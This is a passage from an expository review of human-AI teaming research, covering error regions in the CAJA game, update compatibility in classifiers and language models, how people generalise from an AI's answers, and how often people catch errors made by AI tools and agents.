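This is direct evidence that a less accurate AI can make a better team, but it doesn't show that people learned an error region. Most people can tell a golf ball from a parachute, so they could reject the weighted AI's mistakes on objects without learning where it tended to fail.

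The researchers also stopped training both models early, at a target accuracy of 65%, because fully trained models would have been too accurate for people to add much. A developer who could use a fully trained model would have little reason to choose either of the weaker ones. Even with the weaker models, the better team was only two percentage points more accurate than the standard AI alone.

A follow-up by Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, considers whether people would keep trusting such an AI. The researchers assume that people follow an AI's advice less if it often contradicts them when they feel sure. An AI that neglects the easy cases may then lose the trust it needs on the hard ones. The researchers trained one model to balance two aims: agreeing with people where they are confident and being right where they are not. They also trained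 a separate model for each aim and showed the advice of whichever model was more confident. They used the same kinds of image, but simulated the team's decisions from data on human behaviour.

| AI | AI's accuracy | Simulated team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model balancing both aims | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

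Amin and colleagues emphasise that each model in the pair was less accurate than the standard AI, but together the two were much more accurate, so this result is not an example of giving up accuracy to help the team. A person who always followed the pair would have done better than the simulated team. The single balanced model is a better test of the trade-off. It was about five points less accurate than the standard AI and improved the team by less than two points.

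In the simulation, the AI trained for unsure cases also had an advantage of less than one point over the standard AI, whereas a similar AI had a seven-point advantage in the experiment with real people. The models and samples differed, but the gap suggests that the simulation may assume too severe a loss of trust, at least for a short task.

Other methods control particular kinds of mistake. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) sets one limit on how often the AI may undermine a correct human judgement and another on how often it may fail to help when the person has missed the right answer. In a test with crowdworkers, tightening the second limit led people to recover more of the answers they had missed. The method did not need a model of how much each person trusted the AI.

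None of these methods trains an AI to make errors that fit a short rule. As a possible first step, Bansal and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence threshold in the loss function with the user's mental model. For example, if drivers take over from a car's autopilot in sun glare, training could ignore its performance in glare and concentrate on conditions in which drivers rely on it. But people's beliefs about an AI change as they use it, and retraining changes the errors they are learning about. The developer would have to predict what people will come to believe about a model that is still being trained.

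## Studies in which a better AI did worse with people

A person who has learned when to overrule an AI may start making mistakes again if the AI's errors change. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* by updating Marvin, the AI in CAJA, at round 75 of a 150-round game. The update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

Before the update, Marvin's errors followed a rule with two conditions, such as "blue" and "square". The rule stayed the same for one group of players and gained a third condition for another, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. The researchers call this added condition a compatible update because it introduced no new errors. The remaining group got an incompatible update, with a three-condition rule under which Marvin failed on objects it had previously got right.

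The table shows what happens if a player keeps overriding Marvin on blue squares and nothing else. The incompatible rule is an invented example.

| Marvin's errors after the update | False accepts | False overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Blue squares (unchanged) | None | None, unless Marvin now gets some blue squares right |
| Small blue squares (compatible) | None | Large blue squares |
| Small red circles (incompatible) | Small red circles | All blue squares |

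The compatible update improved players' scores. After the incompatible update, scores fell below the level the researchers expected without an update, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

### How much the update could have helped

The game's payoffs made this result likely. A player who knows the error region would earn 3.2 cents a round when Marvin is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate. Over the last 75 rounds, the update would raise her earnings from $2.40 to $2.55. Accepting a single wrong answer costs 16 cents, which would more than cancel that 15-cent gain.

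A player who didn't notice the change would lose much more. If all the new errors were outside the old region, she would earn at most 1 cent a round by following her old rule.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to workers having to relearn the error boundary, and they describe scores as stabilising again after the disruption, so the loss may be temporary. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) also describes team performance as eventually returning to its earlier level, though more slowly if users can't tell how the AI has changed. If relearning cost a player five false accepts, or 80 cents, the more accurate Marvin would take 400 rounds to make up for it, but the game stopped after 75.

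The comparison with no update is also indirect, because no group played all 150 rounds with the original Marvin. The researchers extrapolated the baseline from another experiment, so it could be too high or too low if the workers in that experiment differed from the workers in this one, or if their scores would have changed in a longer game.

The rule also grew from two literals to three. The workshop version of the paper states that rules with fewer literals are easier to learn, but players in *Beyond Accuracy* scored higher with more literals when the rule had one conjunction, so it is unclear whether the extra literal made the new rule harder or easier.

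Neither problem affects the comparison between the compatible and incompatible updates. Both gave Marvin an accuracy of 85% and a rule with three literals, so the two versions would probably have been about equally easy for a new player to learn. The difference in scores came from what players had already learned. The experiment is good evidence that outdated expectations lower scores, but it doesn't show that a less accurate AI with simpler errors is better in the long run.

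In the hospital example, the new classifier is 98% accurate, up from 95%, so it makes 20 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 50. But it makes errors on the elderly patients whom the doctor has learned not to check. If she used to correct more than 30 of the old errors and now misses all the new ones, more patients will get the wrong decision until she finds out about the new errors.

### Right answers lost in updates

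Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility score as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. To raise this score, they train the new model with the loss *L* + *λD*, where *L* is the usual log-loss and *D* is the same log-loss counted only on cases the old model got right, so those cases get a weight of 1 + *λ*. They found that they could often improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but that high compatibility required a larger loss.

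Ordinary retraining can lose many more previously right answers than the update in the game did. Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, so it must have kept at least 65 of every 80 right answers, a compatibility score (the share of earlier right answers kept) of at least 81%. When the researchers retrained classifiers for reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk on 5,000 examples instead of 200, performance improved, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

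An update with a low compatibility score doesn't necessarily harm the team, though, because the score counts every case that the AI used to get right and now gets wrong, even cases where the person never trusted it. Bansal and colleagues therefore define local compatibility, which considers only the cases that a particular person trusts the AI to get right.

Language models also lose right answers when they are updated. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. The table shows the results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two generations of a Chinese model family. The share of right answers lost is 1 minus the compatibility score.

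| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | +4.5 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 12.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 13.5% |

The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate what a user would notice. The models had to answer those questions without working through them first, and on GPQA they did little better than chance. An updated model can easily get a question wrong that the older one got right by guessing. Luck is a weaker explanation for the losses in programming, because a model is unlikely to write a working program by guessing.

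Sheng and Lu also found that, in mathematics and programming, the old model's confidence poorly predicted which answers would be lost, so a user could not safely assume that an update would preserve the answers the old model had been sure of. *MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier paper on language-model updates, reports that more answers were lost when the gain in accuracy was smaller. It also describes a training method that reduced these losses while keeping most of the gains. Sheng and Lu tested only the models, not people working with them.

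People may also fail to look for new errors because they assume that updates are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked participants to correct a simulated agent that had to collect coloured balls and avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the researchers offered a new version of the agent that followed the corrections more closely but could be worse at the task.

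Participants tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent, although the researchers had told them that updates could make it worse. They judged updates more accurately when they watched the old and new versions side by side in a situation where their scores differed most. Such comparisons might shorten relearning. However, the participants had helped to produce each update, which may have made them more optimistic about it than a doctor would be when her hospital replaces her software.

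### What people infer from one answer

Even if an AI never changes, people can have the wrong expectations about it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge whether it would get another right. The paper calls this the human generalization function.

The paper illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model answers more questions correctly and does at least as well as the first on every question. But a user may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it the single-variable questions too.

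The table shows the example with 100 questions of each kind, under CAJA's payoffs and under payoffs where an error costs only 4 cents, the same amount a right answer earns.

| Model and use | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 4 cents | Score if an error costs 16 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-only model, used for arithmetic | 100 | 0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Better model, used for all three | 200 | 100 | $4.00 | −$8.00 |
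| Better model, used only where it is right | 200 | 0 | $8.00 | $8.00 |

Vafa and colleagues compare the models by their average error on the questions people give them, which is zero for the arithmetic-only model and one third for the better one. That measure leaves out the better model's 100 extra right answers. In this example, the better model is worse for the user only if a wrong answer harms the user more than a right answer helps.

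The better model's error region is also very simple, because it is defined by one condition, "single-variable calculus". A user who saw a few of the model's errors could easily learn to avoid them. The trouble is that users wrongly expect the model to solve these problems, perhaps because people who can do multivariable calculus can usually do single-variable calculus too.

Vafa and colleagues prove that the better model can do worse with people in almost any pair where it gets right everything the weaker one does. The only exceptions are pairs in which the better model is always right or the weaker one is always wrong. But the proof assumes a user who gives the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so it doesn't show that real users would choose so badly.

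To find out how people generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their estimate. On 492 test pairs, it had an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It predicted that people would be more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

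People sometimes made reasonable but wrong inferences about what a model could do. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a large open model, answer an economics question correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It also solved one football puzzle about players swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording.

### GPT-4's reversal at high stakes

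Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. The score is higher when people are confident in answers the model gets right and doubtful of answers it gets wrong. A right answer adds *b*, the person's confidence, and a wrong one adds *α*(1 − *b*), where *α* is the relative weight of an error. The researchers divide the total by its maximum, so a perfect score is 1.

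Someone facing that cost should use the model only if her confidence is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which the researchers call the deployment threshold. The threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. With CAJA's payoffs, *α* is 4, so the threshold is 80%.

| Deployment threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
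| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had the best score of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and the worst at 99%. Alpaca 7B, a much smaller open model, had the worst score at 50% and the best at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

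The evidence for this reversal is weak. GPT-4 was still the best model at 90%, and with a different scoring formula it was still the best at 95%. At 99%, it was only 0.013 behind Alpaca. The scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the researchers give no margin of error. If GPT-4 got a quarter of the questions wrong, its score at 99% depended almost entirely on about 125 of them.

The confidence levels were also estimated. BERT predicted whether someone would revise an estimate, and the researchers used survey averages for the size of the change. At the 99% threshold, errors count so heavily that the score almost equals the average doubt about wrong answers. The scores therefore imply that average confidence in wrong answers was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Someone who was 60% confident and needed to be 99% confident would use neither model, so GPT-4's lower score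 doesn't mean that it would have caused more mistakes.

A reversal could occur even if both models' errors were random. Suppose people are 70% confident in a model after seeing a right answer and 50% confident after seeing a wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time, their average confidence in its wrong answers is 58%. If it is right 80% of the time, its wrong answers more often follow right ones, so their average confidence in its wrong answers rises to 66%. The more accurate model would then score worse at very high stakes, although neither model's errors are easier to predict.

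The result is therefore weak evidence about whether simple or consistent errors help people. A better test would compare equally accurate models whose errors follow different patterns. It would also show people many answers, because they can't learn much about where a model fails from just one.

The table is now mainly of historical interest. All its models are several generations old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalize differently as they learned more about language models.

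### Expectations after many answers

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's expectations of an AI over a longer series of answers. The 240 participants worked with the same simulated AI on three tasks, in random order. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

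Participants' expectations of the AI carried over between tasks. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated, but participants knew they were working with the same AI, and its success on one task could reasonably count as some evidence that it would do well on another. Carrying over part of an estimate is a problem only if people fail to correct it.

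Participants did correct their estimates of how often the AI was right, but slowly. On average, they changed them about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, given how strongly they held their initial beliefs. For example, suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. After one wrong answer, she should lower her estimate to about 54.5%. At half the rate, she would lower it only to about 57%.

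The average doesn't show how often participants left their estimates unchanged. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that this happened 67.3% of the time. When participants did change their estimates, the changes were close to what Bayes' rule implies. They were more likely to make a change after a surprising result. Vafa and colleagues also found that people often don't revise their expectations at all, although in this study every answer was directly relevant to the estimate.

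If people respond in the same way to an updated AI, many of its new errors may not change their expectations. But the experiment did not include an update, and the AI's errors within each task were random, so participants could learn only how often it was right. Participants may also sometimes have changed their minds slightly but left their estimates unchanged, because they rounded them or didn't bother to report the change.

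## Do the results hold outside the game

CAJA leaves out much of what makes an AI's errors hard to learn at work. Its players see a few named features and have no reason to expect Marvin, the game's AI, to fail on one kind of object more than another. They get quick feedback, meet an error about every five rounds, and can press Compute whenever they want the right answer. Other studies have removed some of these advantages, but usually several at a time, so it is hard to say how much each matters.

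### Features that people must find for themselves

A CAJA player can easily describe a failure rule such as "small circles" because the game shows her a size, a colour and a shape. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) gave people AIs that also failed according to short rules, but in StarCraft II, a fast strategy game with far more to look at. The player defends a central base and can either command a squad of marines herself or let the AI do it, according to XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in an online collection of explainable-AI software.

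The researchers altered the AIs to stop attacking and simply move towards the enemy in certain situations, defined by rules that combined the position, health or number of units. Under one rule, the AI failed if there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. The AI performed poorly against about a third of the waves of attackers. Participants, who had all played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, did the task alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after seeing explanations of its behaviour.

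Participants' mental models and scores improved after the explanations, but the researchers found no significant improvement in either without explanations. Yet the rule about the quadrant and the marines has one conjunction and two literals, as does "small circles", which many CAJA players seem to have learned from feedback alone.

The number of possible rules is only part of the difference. A StarCraft player who considers 20 yes-or-no features, for example, would have 760 possible two-condition rules to choose from, compared with 12 for a CAJA player who sees three features. If all situations in the error region were equally likely, a perfect reasoner would still need only about seven errors to narrow the 760 rules down to one or two.

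But she could do that only if "an odd number of marines" was on her list. Few players would think to check whether the number was odd, and that changes whenever a marine dies. A player who noticed only the quadrant would see the AI fail about half the time when an enemy was in it, so its errors would seem random to her.

She would also have trouble telling when the AI had failed. In an early version of the task, a wave's score depended on how many marines survived and on the health of a supply depot. A low score could be the fault of the AI's squad or her own.

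The explanations may have helped by giving players the features they lacked. In an example from XAITK, the AI would have moved to a different location if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen. However, the researchers also led participants through a tutorial, had them read explanations aloud, and showed them examples of good and bad behaviour, any of which could have caused the improvement.

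Some participants who understood the rule drew enemies out of the bottom left quadrant so that the AI would not fail. CAJA players cannot do this because they can only decide whether to accept Marvin's answer. CAJA may therefore understate the value of a good mental model in jobs where people can change the situations the AI faces.

The study is weak evidence that people can't learn such rules without help. Druce and colleagues do not state in their text how many people took part or how long they played before the explanations, and a small study could easily miss a moderate improvement. Because the explanations came last, some of the later gain could have come from practice. *CAMEL*, a summary by Charles River Analytics, the company that led the project, reports that participants learned to rely on the AI only where it performed well, but gives no figures.

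The error rules in this study were short, but the errors of a trained AI may have no short description. Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. It played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. But its score fell sharply when the researchers removed some or all of the enemies, or marked parts of the board as already visited. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations. Anyone who had watched it play would probably have expected it to do better with no enemies, because a person would.

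### Expecting an AI to fail where people would

Some StarCraft participants rejected correct explanations that they understood because they thought a human would never fail that way. Others described the AI as "scared of the big enemies". CAJA players could not easily assume that the AI fails like a human, because no object in the game is harder for a person to judge than any other.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for people's assumption that an AI will find the same tasks easy and hard as they do. They tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice questions from standardised mathematics tests. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a question was unrelated to how many people got that question right.

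Participants nevertheless relied on how hard questions are for people when they predicted the AI's answers. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a question wrong, participants lowered their estimate of the AI's chance of success by about 3 points, and their estimate of another person's chance by 6.5 points. They also lost more confidence in the AI after it failed a question that people find easy, and gained more after it correctly answered one that people find hard. This is one reason for the mistaken inferences that Vafa and colleagues found when they measured the human generalization function.

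ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment is about people's beliefs, which need not improve with the model. A larger concern is that people can learn little from one answer, so Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a longer experiment. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a human or to an AI. Half the questions were "blue" and half were "green". Humans got 78% of the blue questions and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI got 66% right in both groups. After each decision, participants learned only whether their choice had succeeded.

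At the end, participants chose either humans or the AI for ten more questions of each colour. For 59 participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers and came with a description that treated it as an actor. For the other 58, the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". The expected scores in the table are calculated from the success rates.

| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 | Human-like AI | "Black box" AI |
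|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for blue, AI for green (best) | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for both | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| Humans for both, or the reverse of the best choice | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to projection. People who see an AI beat humans on hard questions conclude that it also beats them on easy ones. Removing the AI's human-like features makes people less likely to think of it as a person with a single level of ability.

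Using the AI for everything was a small mistake, though, lowering scores by an average of 1.2 correct answers out of 20. Participants could also easily make it by chance. If a participant tried humans and the AI 15 times each on blue questions, the AI would do at least as well as the humans about 30% of the time. Bad luck could therefore explain much of the 15% in the "black box" group, but it doesn't explain why the other group's figure was more than twice as high.

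The experiment also differs from CAJA in what people had to learn. The AI was equally accurate on both colours, so neither colour marked an error region. Participants had to learn where humans were more accurate than the AI, which depends on human accuracy as well as the AI's.

Projection can also make people abandon a good AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the less understandable mistakes. Of these parents, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with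 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes.

Few parents in either group used Dewey afterwards, about six (1.3%) of those who saw the odder mistakes and about 15 (3.3%) of the rest. The effect on trust is much better supported than the effect on use. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned it down probably missed good advice.

People also have expectations about how good an AI is overall. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and to estimate how many a partner had got right. Without feedback, people with an AI partner thought it had got an average of 3.0 more questions right per set than they had, compared with 0.8 more for people with a human partner.

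Feedback corrected most of this within four to six sets. But at the end, people with a highly accurate AI partner still rated it about 0.6 questions higher than other people rated an equally accurate human partner. Kelly and colleagues also found that people expected an AI's performance to vary less between topics than a person's. Someone who thinks an AI is about equally good at everything has little reason to look for an error region.

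These expectations affect which error regions are easy to learn. A person may need no examples to suspect that an AI will fail on blurred photographs, but many to discover that it fails when the number of marines is odd. Counting conjunctions and literals doesn't capture this difference, because conditions of the same form get the same count even when one is easier to think of.

### Diagrams that are easy or hard to draw

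In CAJA, Marvin gives one of two answers, while a generative tool can produce text, pictures or code. Such a tool often fails at tasks people find easy but succeeds at harder ones. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what it can and can't do a "jagged frontier". Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether these errors discourage people from using the tool in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

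Each of the 577 participants first saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were the simplest diagrams for some participants and the most complex for others. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on each of eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. They had to write the instructions themselves and did not see the results until the end.

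The payment rule gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the tool was worth. The computer drew a random price, and a participant paid that price and used the tool only if her bid was at least as high. A participant who wanted only to maximise her average earnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success. The last column of the table shows these bids.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Chance of success that would justify the bid |
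|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors led to lower bids, but the effect was small. When the tool's success rate in the demonstrations fell from 90% to 50%, the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only 12 percentage points. Participants may have doubted that they could write good instructions, or disliked the risk of losing money.

Bids were similar whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more. In an exploratory analysis, they found signs of this among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI.

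The averages may also hide what people learned. Someone who had worked out that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on those and more on complex ones, and someone who had seen the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. The eight new diagrams included two easier ones, four of medium difficulty and two harder ones, so these differences could cancel out. We would therefore expect similar averages whether people ignored the pattern or learned it well. Reporting the average bids for the easier and harder diagrams separately would show which happened.

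Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing between alignment and clarity. A tool's frontier is aligned if the tool fails where people expect it to, and clear if people are confident about where it fails. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, but people can also gain clarity through experience. Calculators, for example, are nothing like people because they are superhuman at arithmetic and can't use language, but everyone knows what they can do.

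In these terms, Marvin's errors on small circles are clear to a player who has learned the rule, although she had no expectations for them to match. The StarCraft AI's errors were neither aligned nor clear until players saw the explanations. In the diagram experiment, both error patterns depended on complexity, which is easy to notice, so the researchers believe they were about equally clear.

That means the experiment did not test parsimony or stochasticity. The researchers suggest a follow-up in which the errors depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random. They expect such errors to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. Because bids measure only how much people rely on a tool, a follow-up would also need to count correct decisions to test whether people rely on it in the right cases.

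### How long rare errors take to learn

A CAJA player soon has plenty of errors to compare, but many useful AIs are wrong much less often than Marvin. Suppose a person needs to see five errors to find the pattern, which is more than the two a perfect reasoner needed in the earlier example but fewer than the nine or so in the published player's log.

| AI's error rate | Cases needed to see five errors, on average | Cases needed for a 90% chance of seeing five |
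|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in CAJA) | 25 | about 40 |
| 10% | 50 | about 80 |
| 5% | 100 | about 160 |
| 2% | 250 | about 400 |
| 1% | 500 | about 800 |

A doctor who discharges ten patients a day would need 25 working days to see 250 cases. If she noticed only half of the classifier's errors, she would need 50 working days to notice as many. If the errors had two unrelated causes, each responsible for half of them, she would need an average of 500 cases to see five errors from a given cause.

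The doctor would also have to wait 30 days to learn that a patient has stayed well, and by then she would have made about 200 more decisions. A CAJA player who gets something wrong can change her mind in the next round, but the doctor may repeat a mistake for a month before she sees any sign of it. She may also have forgotten details about the patient that weren't in the record.

Rare errors are also usually less useful to learn. With CAJA's payoffs, a player with an AI that is right 98% of the time earns an average of 3.6 cents a round by accepting every recommendation. Knowing exactly where the AI fails would raise this to 3.92 cents, a gain of 0.32 cents. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same knowledge would add 3.2 cents a round.

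Knowing when the AI errs becomes as valuable for the 98% accurate AI if a false accept costs $1.60 instead of 16 cents. But learning from experience then costs more too, because a player who accepts five wrong answers before she finds the rule loses $8.00, compared with 80 cents in CAJA. The game's results therefore apply least well to rare and serious errors, for which a good mental model may be most important.

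A developer can see many more errors than any one user. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a test on 10,000 cases will reveal about 200 errors. The developer could look for a pattern in them and describe it to users, much as the StarCraft researchers explained their AI's failures. A simple error region would still help, because it would be easier to explain and remember. But the developer would have to find a pattern that users can recognize, and users would have to keep watching for it through long periods without errors, when they may become complacent.

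### Catching a language model's errors

People working with language models have no Compute button, so when they suspect an error, they have to find the right answer themselves. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people knew the answer to only about 29% of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. A team that recognised every AI error and used the human's answer in those cases would reach 77.8% accuracy, compared with 100% in CAJA.

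The researchers also showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each, for questions on which the AI had low confidence. Participants' accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI answered correctly, where participants gained 17.4 percentage points. They gained 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, which could have been due to chance.

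Participants tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct. They were members of the public, and some of the questions covered graduate-level science, so many had no good way to judge which suggestion was right. Specialists might have chosen the correct one more often.

Some of the AI's errors fell into groups that are simple to describe. In a test of factual questions, people did well on those they could answer with a single search, while the AI was better at combining several facts. In a test on hidden motives, people detected attempts at manipulation and the AI detected technical threats. Xu and colleagues found these groups by comparing results afterwards, so they have not shown that a user could learn them or use them to decide when to overrule the AI.

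*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. The players formed teams and chose from 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave a final answer.

The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7%, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. In some cases, the teams reached a right answer that neither the players nor the AIs had suggested at first.

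The players resisted wrong advice well when they already knew the answer, keeping 98% of their correct first answers. But in about half of all cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in it. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73.4% of these cases. The reported accuracies also imply that the players were right on only about one in six of the questions that both AIs got wrong.

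The trivia players could often catch an error because they knew the subject, even without knowing where the AI tends to fail. A CAJA player can rely only on knowing where the AI tends to fail, but trivia players needed that knowledge mainly when they didn't know the answer and the two AIs disagreed. In those cases, their success rate at picking the right AI rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

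The results suggest that people can learn within a few hours which AI to trust, but the figures may overstate how much they learned. Teams did unusually badly in the first rounds, since picking at random would have given about 50%. Later choices may also have been easier, because each game had its own theme and teams could choose different AIs for each round.

Another part of the game tested the players' mental models more directly. The AIs could answer some questions on their own unless a team "muted" them. The team had to decide before hearing the question, so it could rely only on what it expected of the AI. Teams muted AIs up to 30% more often on topics where AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, which suggests that the teams had learned simple rules about where the AIs failed.

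Muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73% of the decisions to mute came too late. Gor and colleagues calculated these figures by estimating what would have happened if teams had muted at other times. They also chose questions that exploited known weaknesses of AIs and of people, so players saw far more errors than they would with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time.

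People catch fewer errors when several AI agents do most of the work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and specialist agents. The person detected 12% of the specialists' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The lead agent made 45–61% of all errors and caught 41–48% of them, including many of its own.

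The person also made mistakes, such as giving the agents the wrong data folder, which the lead agent corrected. When the person noticed a problem, an agent usually fixed it. The person had no equivalent of the Compute button, so they had to rely on the agents even after finding an error. If the count included only errors that somebody noticed, the person's true detection rate was even lower.
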